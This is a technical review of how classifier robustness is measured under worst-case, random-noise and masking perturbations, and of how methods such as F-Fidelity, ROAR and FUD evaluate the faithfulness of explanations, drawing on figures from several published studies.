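Two networks' accuracy curves can cross. Bosman and colleagues found crossings between distributions of safe distances, and Risse and colleagues found them between the accuracy curves of small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, using the ℓ∞ norm. At ε = 1/255, a network with adversarial training had a robust error of 38%, and one trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss had 43%. At 4/255 the errors were 68% and 57%, and at 8/255 they were 92% and 73%. All three sizes are common in published tests, so the choice of size determines which network looks better.

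Testing two classifiers at a finite set of perturbation sizes can't guarantee which is more robust at other sizes. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists with no sizes in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every size on the first list and the other is more robust at every size on the second.

A full curve can also show when a network is too closely fitted to the perturbation size used in training. On MNIST and a dataset of clothing images, Risse and colleagues found that the slope of some curves changed at about the size targeted in training. Training may have moved the boundary only just beyond that size.

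The usual single-number summary is the area under the curve. An input with a boundary distance of 0.3 adds 1/N to the curve's height from 0 to 0.3, so it adds 0.3/N to the area. The area under a worst-case curve is therefore the average boundary distance, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. In the two-cloud example, this average is 2.01.

Scionis and colleagues use this area to rank defences. For each test input, they take the greatest distance among the competing models, and they use these distances to draw the curve of an ideal defence. A model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the ideal one. This avoids choosing a reference perturbation size ε, which matters in their data because 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking when they varied ε under the ℓ₂ norm.

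The area under the curve is still an average distance, so it can hide fragile inputs. The left end of the curve is more useful to someone who cares only about tiny perturbations.

The accuracy curve also depends on the attack. Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks and scored each by how close its curve came to the lowest curve that all their attacks together could produce. For one ImageNet model under the ℓ₂ norm, AutoAttack, a standard combination, scored 93.7% and their largest combination scored 98.4%. For most models both scored above 95%, so attacks of this quality usually give similar curves.

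### Why random noise gives a different curve

Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies at a distance d. Gaussian noise changes every element of the input independently, by random amounts with standard deviation σ. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the input across. That component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the input has. The probability of an error is therefore

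P(error) = Φ(−d/σ).

The length of the noise grows with the number of dimensions, n, and is about σ√n. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image when σ = 0.1, the boundary must be 0.23 away from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the noise has a length of about 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the boundary. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a length of about 0.17 and would usually be too short to reach the boundary in any direction.

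The table gives the same calculation for other error rates in 3,072 dimensions, where the noise has a length of about 55σ.

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the boundary | Noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 18 |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 12 |

If the noise is only as long as the distance to the boundary, the chance of an error is less than one in 10⁶⁰⁰, because almost every direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary.

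Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove similar results for other kinds of random noise. Their proofs require only that the boundary near the input fits between two parallel planes. On VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, their formula closely matched the measured size of the noise needed to change 1.5% of the labels. For ℓ₂ noise and 224-by-224-pixel images, the formula gives a noise length about 200 times the boundary distance.

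The simple relationship between random and worst-case robustness breaks down when the boundary is strongly curved. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) uses the boundary's curvature to derive limits on the difference between the two. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) points out that the shortest distance alone doesn't determine how robust a prediction is. For example, with σ = 1, an input at distance 1 from a single flat boundary has a 15.9% chance of an error. An input midway between two parallel boundaries, each at distance 1.2, has a 23.0% chance, even though its nearest boundary is farther away.

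If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With 1% errors and σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23. Ford and colleagues take this bound from a theorem about Gaussian distributions, so it holds for any network and any boundary. However, it applies to the noisy copies and doesn't guarantee that an error lies that close to the original image.

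### Tests on trained networks

Ford and colleagues checked the flat-boundary formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and ran an attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For most images, this distance was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most. Its distances were larger than its errors under noise would suggest, so noise tests would understate how much the training had increased them.

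For a single image, the formula can give a fair estimate of the distance to one class but still overestimate the distance to the nearest boundary. When Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that error rate, the formula predicts a poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189. An attack free to choose any label found another class, the indri, at only 0.024.

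Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial and random perturbations on the same images. For the three smaller datasets they trained networks to separate pairs of classes, and for ImageNet they used existing classifiers. They attacked each image and recorded the length of the smallest successful perturbation they found. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations of the image, up to a fixed multiple of that length, and counted the image as vulnerable if any caused an error. The table gives results for test images, with medians over pairs of classes for the smaller datasets.

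| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Vulnerable to the attack | Of those, vulnerable to noise at 2 times the attack's length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
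| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

At twice the attack's length, 2,000 random perturbations almost never produced an error on an image that an attack could easily change. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random sampling is very inefficient at detecting adversarial weakness. Ford and colleagues stress that errors under noise and adversarial errors are closely connected. The two positions are compatible. If the boundary is roughly flat, noise long enough to cause errors 1% of the time reveals that the boundary is nearby, but on a CIFAR-10 image that noise is 24 times as long as the attack.

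The largest noise changes the classification of more images than a flat boundary can explain. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε from an image, a perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ crosses it with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). For CIFAR-10 and a radius ten times the distance, this bound is about one in ten million. With 2,000 draws per image, noise should change the classification of at most about one image in 5,000, but it changed 41% of them.

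One possible reason is that the attack searched for the smallest change along a single adversarial direction and missed a closer boundary crossing. The boundary may also curve around the image, as Paiton and colleagues found in many directions at once, or the noise may have been heavy enough to make the images unlike anything in the training data. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

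### Persistence

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) summarize the random-noise curve around an input with one number, its γ-persistence. This is the largest noise level σ such that, at every level below it, at least a fraction γ of the noisy copies keep the input's label. They usually set γ to 0.7 and estimate γ-persistence with a binary search over noise levels.

If the boundary is flat, the 0.7-persistence is 1.9 times the boundary distance, because Φ(1/1.9) is about 0.7. A thin spike of another class can shorten the boundary distance but barely affects persistence, because random noise rarely lands in it.

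Bell and colleagues compared natural images with adversarial images made from them. For a convolutional MNIST network with 64 channels, the average persistence was 0.81 for natural images and 0.087 for adversarial ones. For VGG-16 on ImageNet goldfinches, natural images had about 13 times the persistence of adversarial ones. The order reversed for very simple networks. In the most heavily regularised one, adversarial images had a persistence of 12.2 and natural images 1.9, because the attacks had to change the images so much that they ended up far inside the new region.

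Part of the gap in the larger networks would appear with any boundary, because attacks usually stop soon after crossing it. A straight path from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version of it gives better evidence about the boundary's shape. Persistence dropped suddenly where the path crossed the boundary, whereas at a flat boundary it would fall steadily to zero and rise at the same rate on the other side. Bell and colleagues therefore infer that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class.

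The MNIST figures also show that the flat-boundary formula works poorly at high error rates. Attacks on the 64-channel network averaged about 2.8 in length. A flat boundary at that distance would give a persistence of about 5.3, more than six times the measured value. At the measured persistence, the noise is eight times as long as the average attack, so it probably reaches parts of the boundary largely unrelated to the part nearest the input.

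### How large a mask is

Masking just 5% of an image can be a large perturbation. Its Euclidean length depends on the colours removed and on what replaces them. A typical CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 1, an average value of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The average squared value is 0.47² + 0.25² ≈ 0.283. Blacking out 51 random pixels sets 153 colour values to zero, so the length of the change is about √(153 × 0.283) ≈ 6.6. Filling those pixels with the average colour instead gives about √(153 × 0.25²) ≈ 3.1.

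| Pixels masked | Length if black | Length if average colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 51 (5%) | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| 205 (20%) | 13.2 | 6.2 |
| 512 (50%) | 20.9 | 9.8 |

These are large changes by the standards of adversarial research. Paiton and colleagues found that nearly all CIFAR-10 images had a boundary within 0.25 after standard training. The reference size for robustness tests on this dataset, which Scionis and colleagues also use, is 0.5. Blacking out 5% of an average image moves it 26 times the first distance and 13 times the second, and blacking out even one pixel moves it farther than either. The 5% change is also larger than the distance between the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images with different labels, which Risse and colleagues found to be 3.61 among 10,000 images.

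But a random mask isn't directed toward the boundary. If its direction were random, a change of length 6.6 in 3,072 dimensions would act like Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12. With a flat boundary, the chance of an error would be about 1.8% at distance 0.25 and about 0.001% at distance 0.5. So accuracy can stay high under a 5% mask even when the boundary is very close to every image, and a masking curve that starts flat is not evidence that the boundary is far away.

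This estimate is only a guide, because masks don't perturb images in random directions. A black mask darkens every pixel it touches and adds sharp edges. The mask's position also matters. When Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels, images with many such pixels tolerated more noise than predicted before VGG-19 misclassified them, possibly because white pixels often belong to the background. A mask over the background may likewise be a large perturbation that doesn't change the predicted class.

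There are also more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, so random draws give little information about the most damaging mask. Finding that mask requires an attack that chooses which pixels to blank. Scionis and colleagues include attacks limited by the number of altered elements, but these also choose the new values and aren't restricted to blanking. AutoAttack doesn't cover this kind of perturbation, so there is no established reference curve for it.

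Words have no comparable length. Masking one word in a sentence of twenty is a 5% mask whether the word is "the" or "not".

### Other reasons for a drop

Accuracy can fall under masking even when the decision boundary is not close to the original inputs. A photograph with half its pixels black is out of distribution for a network trained on whole photographs, so the network may label such images badly even if no small change to the original would alter its label. The mask can also remove the evidence for the correct label, for instance by completely covering a small bird, and then no classifier could be expected to get it right.

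The wrong labels give some indication of the cause. Networks often assign one label to most inputs of an unfamiliar kind. The DenseNet, for example, labelled every random-pixel image as a bird. If masked cats, ships and trucks all receive the same label, the masking has probably moved them into a region where the network assigns that label to most inputs. This also affects agreement curves, because two models that both label heavily masked images as birds will agree almost perfectly on them, whatever their boundaries look like near real photographs.

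A more direct check is to fade the mask in gradually and note when the label changes. If the label changes when a mask of length 6.6 is 2% of the way in, there is a boundary within about 0.13 of the original image. If it changes only at 90%, there is no nearby boundary along that path, though there may be one in another direction. Changing the fill colour also helps, but it alters the length of the perturbation. Zheng and colleagues deal with unfamiliar inputs by training the classifier further on masked ones.

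### Averages over every small change

The curves for random perturbations so far all rest on samples. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) instead tests every perturbation of one kind. The classifier is a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, and it sorts recordings into 35 spoken commands. Each input is a table of sound-event counts, with 140 frequency bands and 5-millisecond time steps. A perturbation moves a single count to the previous or next time step.

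Dikmen tested 725,070 such changes to 100 recordings, classifying each altered recording separately because the software let recordings in the same batch affect one another's labels. Reversing the order within batches changed 531 of 9,981 labels in the full validation set, which would have hidden the effect of the perturbations.

| Effect of the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Label stays the same | 699,250 | 96.4% |
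| Correct label becomes wrong | 5,157 | 0.7% |
| Wrong label becomes correct | 9,031 | 1.2% |
| Wrong label becomes another wrong label | 11,632 | 1.6% |

With each recording weighted equally, the perturbations raised average accuracy from 84.00% to 84.54%. As with the flips caused by compression, corrections and new errors offset each other, and here there were more corrections. The network would therefore have looked completely robust to these changes on an ordinary accuracy curve.

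Moving one count could turn 13 of the 84 recordings that the network had labelled correctly into errors, so the worst-case accuracy over the same perturbations was 71%. Five recordings accounted for 93.21% of the harmful changes, and two of them for 68.47%.

A tester who tried 100 random changes on each of the 84 recordings would expect to find only 7.6 of the 13 vulnerable ones. Concentrating the same number of tests on the quarter of recordings with the smallest gap between their top two scores would raise this to 9.4. But one vulnerable recording, for which only one of 6,941 possible changes was harmful, had a fairly ordinary gap, so this strategy would never test it.

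The study covers one main network and only two or three recordings of each command, so the figure of 13 in 84 is a rough estimate of how common such weaknesses are. The changes are also artificial, because real variation in timing would usually alter many counts at once.

Dikmen repeated the count on two smaller spiking networks that differed only in their random seeds. They had almost equal validation accuracy, 72.3% and 72.5%, but the second changed its label 5.2 times as often as the first. Nearly all of the difference came from four recordings. The second network was still correct under every tested change on 70 recordings, compared with 67 for the first, so which network is more robust depends on whether one counts label changes or recordings that were always classified correctly.

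## An experiment that measured both: fine-tuning with random masking

Researchers also use masking to test explanations of a classifier's predictions. An explainer scores every element of an input by its importance to the prediction, and the highest-scoring elements form the explanation. For a photograph of a bird, these might be the pixels of the head and beak. If the classifier relied on those pixels, deleting them should make it fail, while deleting the same number of background pixels should make little difference.

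But the network may also fail because an image with deleted pixels differs from the images it was trained on. Zheng and colleagues designed F-Fidelity to avoid this problem by testing explanations on a copy of the network fine-tuned on randomly masked inputs. They then compared the copy with the original to see whether fine-tuning had moved the decision boundary.

### Scoring an explanation by deletion

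F-Fidelity builds on two older scores. The first, Fid⁺, is

Fid⁺ = (1/N) Σ (1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − 1[f(xᵢ without its explanation) = yᵢ]),

which is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy after deleting each input's explanation. Fid⁻ is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy when only the explanation remains. A good explanation has a high Fid⁺ and a low Fid⁻. For example, if a network is right on 73% of whole images, 30% of images without their explanations and 65% of explanations alone, Fid⁺ is 0.43 and Fid⁻ is 0.08.

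Both scores can be badly misleading. Zheng and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Blacking out a random 10% of the pixels lowered its accuracy from 73.23% to 41.81%. An explainer that picked pixels at random would therefore get a Fid⁺ of about 0.31 on this network. Zheng and colleagues report that these scores sometimes rate random explanations above ones that match the known correct answer.

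Black pixels can also add evidence. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Blacking out part of a black cat may make the network more confident that the cat is black.

### Retraining and its information leak

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester uses one explainer to rank the pixels in every image by importance, deletes the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Deleted pixels are then a normal part of the training data. If accuracy is still high, the explainer supposedly missed the important pixels.

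But the shape of the deleted area can reveal the label. If an explainer outlines birds accurately, deleting the pixels it highlights leaves bird-shaped holes, and the new network can learn to recognise birds from the holes. Accuracy then stays high, so a good explainer gets a poor score. Rong and colleagues identified this problem in 2022.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe another flaw in ROAR. Many explainers give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so these pixels remain. They often lie on the object itself, for instance where its features are even stronger evidence for another class, and the retrained network can learn from them. With 90% of pixels deleted, all three explainers they tested looked worse than random deletion on three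 image datasets. When they kept the top-ranked pixels and deleted the rest, Integrated Gradients consistently did best of the three, as they had expected from its theory.

ROAR is also slow, because every explainer needs its own retrained network and explanations for the whole training set. Comparing two explainers on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, took Zheng and colleagues 7,378 seconds with ROAR and 4,026 with F-Fidelity. Each further explainer would add about 3,700 seconds with ROAR and 550 with F-Fidelity.

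### How F-Fidelity works

R-Fidelity, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, keeps the original network and deletes less. It removes a random fraction α of the explanation, repeats this with different random choices and averages the results. The altered inputs are closer to real ones, but removing half of a large explanation still deletes a lot, and some networks fail after even a small deletion.

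F-Fidelity adds two steps. The tester first copies the network and trains the copy on the true labels of inputs with up to a fraction β of their elements randomly masked. These masks don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak its explanations, and one copy serves for every explainer. The tester then deletes part of each explanation as in R-Fidelity, but never more than a fraction β of the whole input. For an input with n elements and an explanation of s elements, the fraction of the explanation to delete is

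α⁺ = min(α, βn/s).

The same cap applies to deletions outside the explanation, with n − s in place of s. By default, α is 0.5, β is 0.1, and each score is an average over 50 random deletions.

For example, a CIFAR-100 image has 1,024 pixels, so the cap is 102. If the explanation covers 102 pixels, F-Fidelity deletes half of them, or 51. If it covers 512 pixels, half would be 256, which is over the cap, so F-Fidelity deletes 102.

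The cap changes what Fid⁻ measures. The original Fid⁻ measures whether the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction. F-Fidelity keeps at least 90% of the image, so its version measures only whether the network still predicts correctly without a few of the low-ranked pixels.

Even with the cap, the test masks also differ from the random masks used to fine-tune the copy, because their deletions are far more concentrated. Suppose an explanation covers 205 pixels, a fifth of the image. A random training mask of 102 pixels would delete about 20 of them, but F-Fidelity deletes 102 pixels that all come from the explanation.

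Because of the cap, a tester can also use the score to infer how large the correct explanation is. Suppose a digit fills 25% of an image and an explainer correctly ranks all the digit's pixels first. As the tester increases the explanation size from zero, F-Fidelity deletes more of the digit and Fid⁺ rises. At 20%, the deletion reaches its cap of 10% of the image and the score levels off. Beyond 25%, the explanation includes background, so the same number of deletions removes less of the digit and the score falls. Zheng and colleagues proved a version of this result under idealised assumptions and found the expected pattern on coloured digits, though with smoother transitions.

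### What fine-tuning did to accuracy

Zheng and colleagues compared original and fine-tuned networks on three datasets: CIFAR-100 (images), Boiler (sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults) and SST2 (sentences with positive or negative sentiment). The table shows accuracy in per cent at three masking ratios. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence step by step.

| Data and network | Original, 0% | Original, 5% | Original, 10% | Fine-tuned, 0% | Fine-tuned, 5% | Fine-tuned, 10% |
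|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 73.23 | 56.70 | 41.81 | 73.10 | 73.12 | 72.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 50.25 | 46.19 | 39.87 | 46.91 | 47.05 | 47.30 |
| Boiler, LSTM | 80.14 | 67.78 | 61.53 | 77.22 | 72.64 | 73.19 |
| Boiler, convolutional | 82.22 | 68.89 | 57.92 | 86.39 | 74.03 | 63.89 |
| SST2, LSTM | 82.45 | 80.28 | 79.82 | 82.68 | 80.16 | 79.24 |
| SST2, transformer | 80.85 | 77.29 | 73.28 | 80.73 | 81.08 | 78.90 |

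Fine-tuning the ResNet left its clean accuracy almost unchanged and removed nearly all of the loss under masking. Deleting a random 10% of the pixels lowers the original network's accuracy by 31 points and the fine-tuned copy's by only 0.13. F-Fidelity relies on this small loss, because if deleting the pixels an explanation selects lowers the copy's accuracy much more, the choice of pixels must be responsible.

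The results for the other networks were less consistent. The ViT lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy, and at 5% masking the copy was less than a point better than the original. Fine-tuning raised the clean accuracy of the convolutional network for Boiler by 4.2 points but hardly reduced its sensitivity to masking. At 10% masking, the copy lost 22.5 points, compared with 24.3 for the original.

On SST2, the original LSTM already tolerated masking, and the copy was slightly worse at both masking ratios. The transformer benefited more. At 10% masking, the original lost 7.6 points and the copy lost 1.8. Zheng and colleagues describe language models as naturally robust to masking, but their figures support this better for the LSTM than for the transformer.

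These accuracies have no error bars, so small differences may not mean much. SST2 has 872 test sentences, so the transformer's two clean accuracies differ by a single sentence.

### Whether the global boundary stayed in place

Zheng and colleagues then examined the CIFAR-100 ResNet more closely, using several values of β and masking ratios from 0.05 to 0.50. They concluded from accuracy and agreement on clean and masked images that fine-tuning preserved the global boundary and smoothed the local one.

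They had expected this because the random masks ignore the class of the image, and because random masking resembles dropout and added noise, which can smooth a boundary. But masks that ignore the class can still affect some classes more than others, so the first reason is not decisive. Black specks, for example, probably change a picture of a cloud more than one of a leopard. The ViT's loss of clean accuracy also shows that random masking can change a network's clean predictions.

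For the ResNet, nearly equal clean accuracy is weak evidence that the boundary stayed in place. By the earlier bounds on disagreement, two networks with error rates of 26.77% and 26.90% can disagree on anywhere from 0.13% to 53.67% of inputs, or 13 to 5,367 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. The next table gives this range for every pair of networks, and the highest agreement their accuracies allow at 10% masking if both see the same masked inputs.

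| Data and network | Possible disagreement on clean inputs | Highest possible agreement at 10% masking |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.13% to 53.67% | 68.84% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 3.34% to 100% | 92.57% |
| Boiler, LSTM | 2.92% to 42.64% | 88.34% |
| Boiler, convolutional | 4.17% to 31.39% | 94.03% |
| SST2, LSTM | 0.23% to 34.87% | 99.42% |
| SST2, transformer | 0.12% to 38.42% | 94.38% |

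The claim that the global boundary survived therefore depends on the agreement measurement. Zheng and colleagues describe agreement on clean images as high, but they only plot it and give no percentage in the text. They also measured it only for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, so clean accuracy is the only evidence for the other five pairs.

A separately trained network gives a baseline for judging whether agreement is high. Jiang and colleagues found that two networks that differ only in their random seeds often disagree at about the same rate as each one errs. If that holds here, a second ResNet trained from scratch would disagree with the original on about 27% of clean images and agree on 73%. Agreement between the original and its fine-tuned copy would have to be well above 73% to show that fine-tuning preserved more of the boundary than training a new network would.

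The copy starts from the original's weights, which makes higher agreement likely. But Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned it with the same settings as the original training, which for this ResNet meant 100 passes through the data, so the boundary had plenty of opportunity to move.

Even perfect agreement on clean test images wouldn't show that the boundary stayed in place between them.

### What falling agreement means

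As β increased, the copies became more accurate on masked images but agreed less with the original. The ResNet copy fine-tuned with a large β was still more than 60% accurate when half of each image was masked. The original's accuracy with only a tenth masked is below 40% in the text but 41.81% in the accuracy table, so the two figures may come from different runs or random masks. Zheng and colleagues interpret the fall in agreement as a sign that the network learns slightly different boundaries when β is larger.

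Whether this is right depends on which predictions they compared. They write that they measured agreement "with the original model" at each masking ratio, while the plot's caption refers to the "original prediction". They may have had both networks classify the same masked image, or they may have compared the copy's label for the masked image with the original's label for the clean one. The text is unclear about which they did, and the two comparisons have very different limits at 10% masking.

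| What the original network classifies | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The same masked image as the copy | 14.78% | 68.84% |
| The clean image | 46.20% | 99.74% |

If both networks saw the masked images, low agreement is unavoidable. The original is wrong on 58% of them and the copy on only 27%, so the two must disagree on at least 31%, even if they give the same label to every clean image.

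Agreement would also be expected to fall as β increases, because a more accurate copy makes fewer of the original's mistakes. Suppose the original is right on 10% of images with half their pixels masked. A copy that is right on 30% of them can agree with the original on as many as 80%, but a copy that is right on 60% can agree on at most 50%.

Zheng and colleagues report that agreement falls as β rises, although they don't say at which masking ratios. They more likely gave both networks the same masked images than showed the original the clean ones. If the original had seen clean images, agreement should usually have risen with β at high masking ratios, because a copy that tolerates masking will more often give the label that the original gave to the whole image. A fall would then suggest that the copy's boundary had moved.

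Agreement at 0% masking for each β would be the most informative number, because both comparisons are identical there and unfamiliar black pixels can't affect the result. If agreement on these clean images falls as β rises, the boundary between the classes has moved, but a fall only on masked images may be because the original model fails on them.

### The case for moderate masking

Zheng and colleagues recommend a moderate β, such as 0.10, because a larger β allows larger deletions but makes the copy behave less like the original under masking. β can also be kept small because the copy only needs to handle as much deletion as the test will use. They varied β, α and the number of random deletions on 400 images of coloured digits and found that the rankings of explanations were stable.

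To check whether fine-tuning changed the explanations, the experiment compared GradCAM heat maps for the original and fine-tuned networks on a few Tiny-ImageNet images. GradCAM combines a network's internal feature maps into a coarse picture of the regions that support a class. The two networks' heat maps highlighted similar regions and differed slightly in intensity.

This comparison matters because two networks can give the same labels for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that agreement in predictions doesn't imply agreement in attributions, the importance scores that explainers produce. However, comparing a few coarse maps by eye can miss large differences in the two networks' scores for individual pixels. A stronger check would be to correlate these scores over the whole test set, using several explainers.

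### Better rankings of explanations

The best evidence for F-Fidelity comes from tests where the correct ranking of explanations is known. Zheng and colleagues took an explanation from an established explainer and replaced increasing proportions of it with noise, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. Noisier versions should be worse, so Fid⁺ should fall as noise increases. They tested explanation sizes from 5% to 95% of the input and calculated the rank correlation between the noise level and the overall score. A perfect method has a correlation of −1, while a method with a positive correlation tends to score noisier explanations higher.

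The table shows the results for ResNets. SmoothGrad Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and LayerCAM is a variant of GradCAM.

| Images and explainer | Ordinary Fid⁺ | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
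| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did at least as well as the alternatives in all five cases, but R-Fidelity, which doesn't fine-tune the network, matched it in three. Fine-tuning made a visible difference only for GradCAM and LayerCAM on CIFAR-100, where the rankings were still far from perfect. On Fid⁻, all four methods ranked the explanations correctly in every case.

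The masks' shapes may have caused the positive correlations for ordinary Fid⁺. GradCAM highlights compact regions, and adding noise to its explanations scatters the deleted pixels across the image. The original CIFAR-100 network is very sensitive to scattered black pixels, so deleting the pixels chosen by a noisier explanation could disrupt its predictions more and produce a higher score. Fine-tuning on scattered masks removes much of that sensitivity, which would explain why F-Fidelity improved the ranking.

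Fine-tuning also helped with an LSTM on the Boiler data. The correlation between noise and Fid⁻ should be +1, and it was 0.22 for ordinary Fid⁻, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. On text, ordinary fidelity scores already gave nearly perfect rankings. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first testing a network's accuracy under random masking, and using the simpler scores if accuracy barely falls.

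F-Fidelity can also compare different explainers. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradCAM did better than a plain gradient map on both scores, with a higher Fid⁺ (0.229 against 0.202) and a lower Fid⁻ (0.055 against 0.105). GradCAM also did better on both scores on ImageNet, but the researchers drew the 500 test images from the same 5,000 images they used to fine-tune the network. They caution that this fine-tuned copy is suitable only for comparing explainers within that set.

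The noise experiments show that F-Fidelity can detect damage to an explanation, but not that it measures what the original network relied on. Replacing an explanation with noise makes it worse for any network that uses roughly the same parts of the image as the original, so a fine-tuned copy could rank the noisy versions correctly even if it relied on somewhat different pixels.

### Whether the test still concerns the original network

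Both terms of the F-Fidelity score come from the fine-tuned copy, which TrustAI4S Lab's *Finetune Fidelity (F-Fidelity)*, the method's project page, calls a "proxy model for evaluation". The original network affects the score only through the explanations. F-Fidelity therefore measures whether an explanation of the original network picks out the pixels that matter to the fine-tuned copy.

Fine-tuning can make the test reject an explanation that is faithful to the original network. As an extreme example, suppose the original recognises ships only by their funnels. During fine-tuning, masks sometimes hide parts of the funnel, and the copy learns to use the water as well. The two networks still give the same label to every clean photograph. But an explainer that correctly highlights the funnel now gets a low Fid⁺, because the copy still recognises the ship by the water after the funnel is removed.

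High agreement on clean images doesn't rule this out. The accuracies under masking show that the CIFAR-100 ResNet and its fine-tuned copy give different labels on at least 31% of images when a tenth of the pixels are masked. Zheng and colleagues can reasonably reply that most of this difference comes from the original network's failure on unfamiliar images, and that they intended to remove that failure. But fine-tuning could also have changed which features the network uses, and accuracy alone can't separate the two effects.

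The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires importance scores to predict the effects of changing the input, and requires the model to have been trained on changes of that kind. The original ResNet does not meet the second requirement for masking. Its fine-tuned copy largely does, but a successful test on the copy shows only that the explanation is faithful to the copy.

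Zhu and colleagues object to retraining or fine-tuning the network in general, because they want to assess explanations of the original model. They leave the network unchanged and try to make the altered images realistic. Their method, FUD, replaces the deleted pixels with noise and fills the gaps using a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, while keeping the remaining pixels fixed. In the later steps, FUD also uses the classifier's gradient to push the filling away from the predicted class, so that it doesn't add new evidence for that class.

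FUD was tested with 11 explainers on 1,000 ImageNet images. For a ResNet-50, a detector of unusual images scored 0.90 at telling images from ordinary deletion tests apart from real photographs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.69 for FUD's filled images, so they were more familiar to the network than the ordinary deletion images but still somewhat unusual. The network's confidence also fell more steadily as FUD removed features, although a steady fall doesn't prove that the explanation is right.

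FUD's filling could lower the network's confidence without removing any visible evidence. It follows the classifier's gradient away from a class, as many adversarial attacks do, and in ordinary networks the boundary is close enough for tiny changes to alter the label. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient term can amplify adversarial effects when the tester keeps only unimportant features, so they test only the important ones. FUD also takes a few seconds per image at each deletion level.

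Cai and colleagues propose a compromise called KAFT-C. It keeps the pixels that an explainer ranks highest, deletes the rest and fine-tunes only the network's last layer on the altered images, so the earlier layers still extract the same features. KAFT-C needs only 10% of the training images and is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. However, it trains on masks from the explainer being tested, so the shape of a mask could again leak the label. Training only the last layer on F-Fidelity's random masks would avoid that leak and keep the fine-tuned copy closer to the original network, but the last layer alone may not be able to correct for missing pixels.

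These methods may not measure quite the same thing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses eight measures of faithfulness and concludes that "faithfulness" refers to a shared but incompletely specified relation between a model and its explanation. For example, one measure tests how far a score falls after deletion, and another tests whether the importance scores predict the size of each change. So an explanation could have a low F-Fidelity score and a high FUD score without either calculation being wrong.

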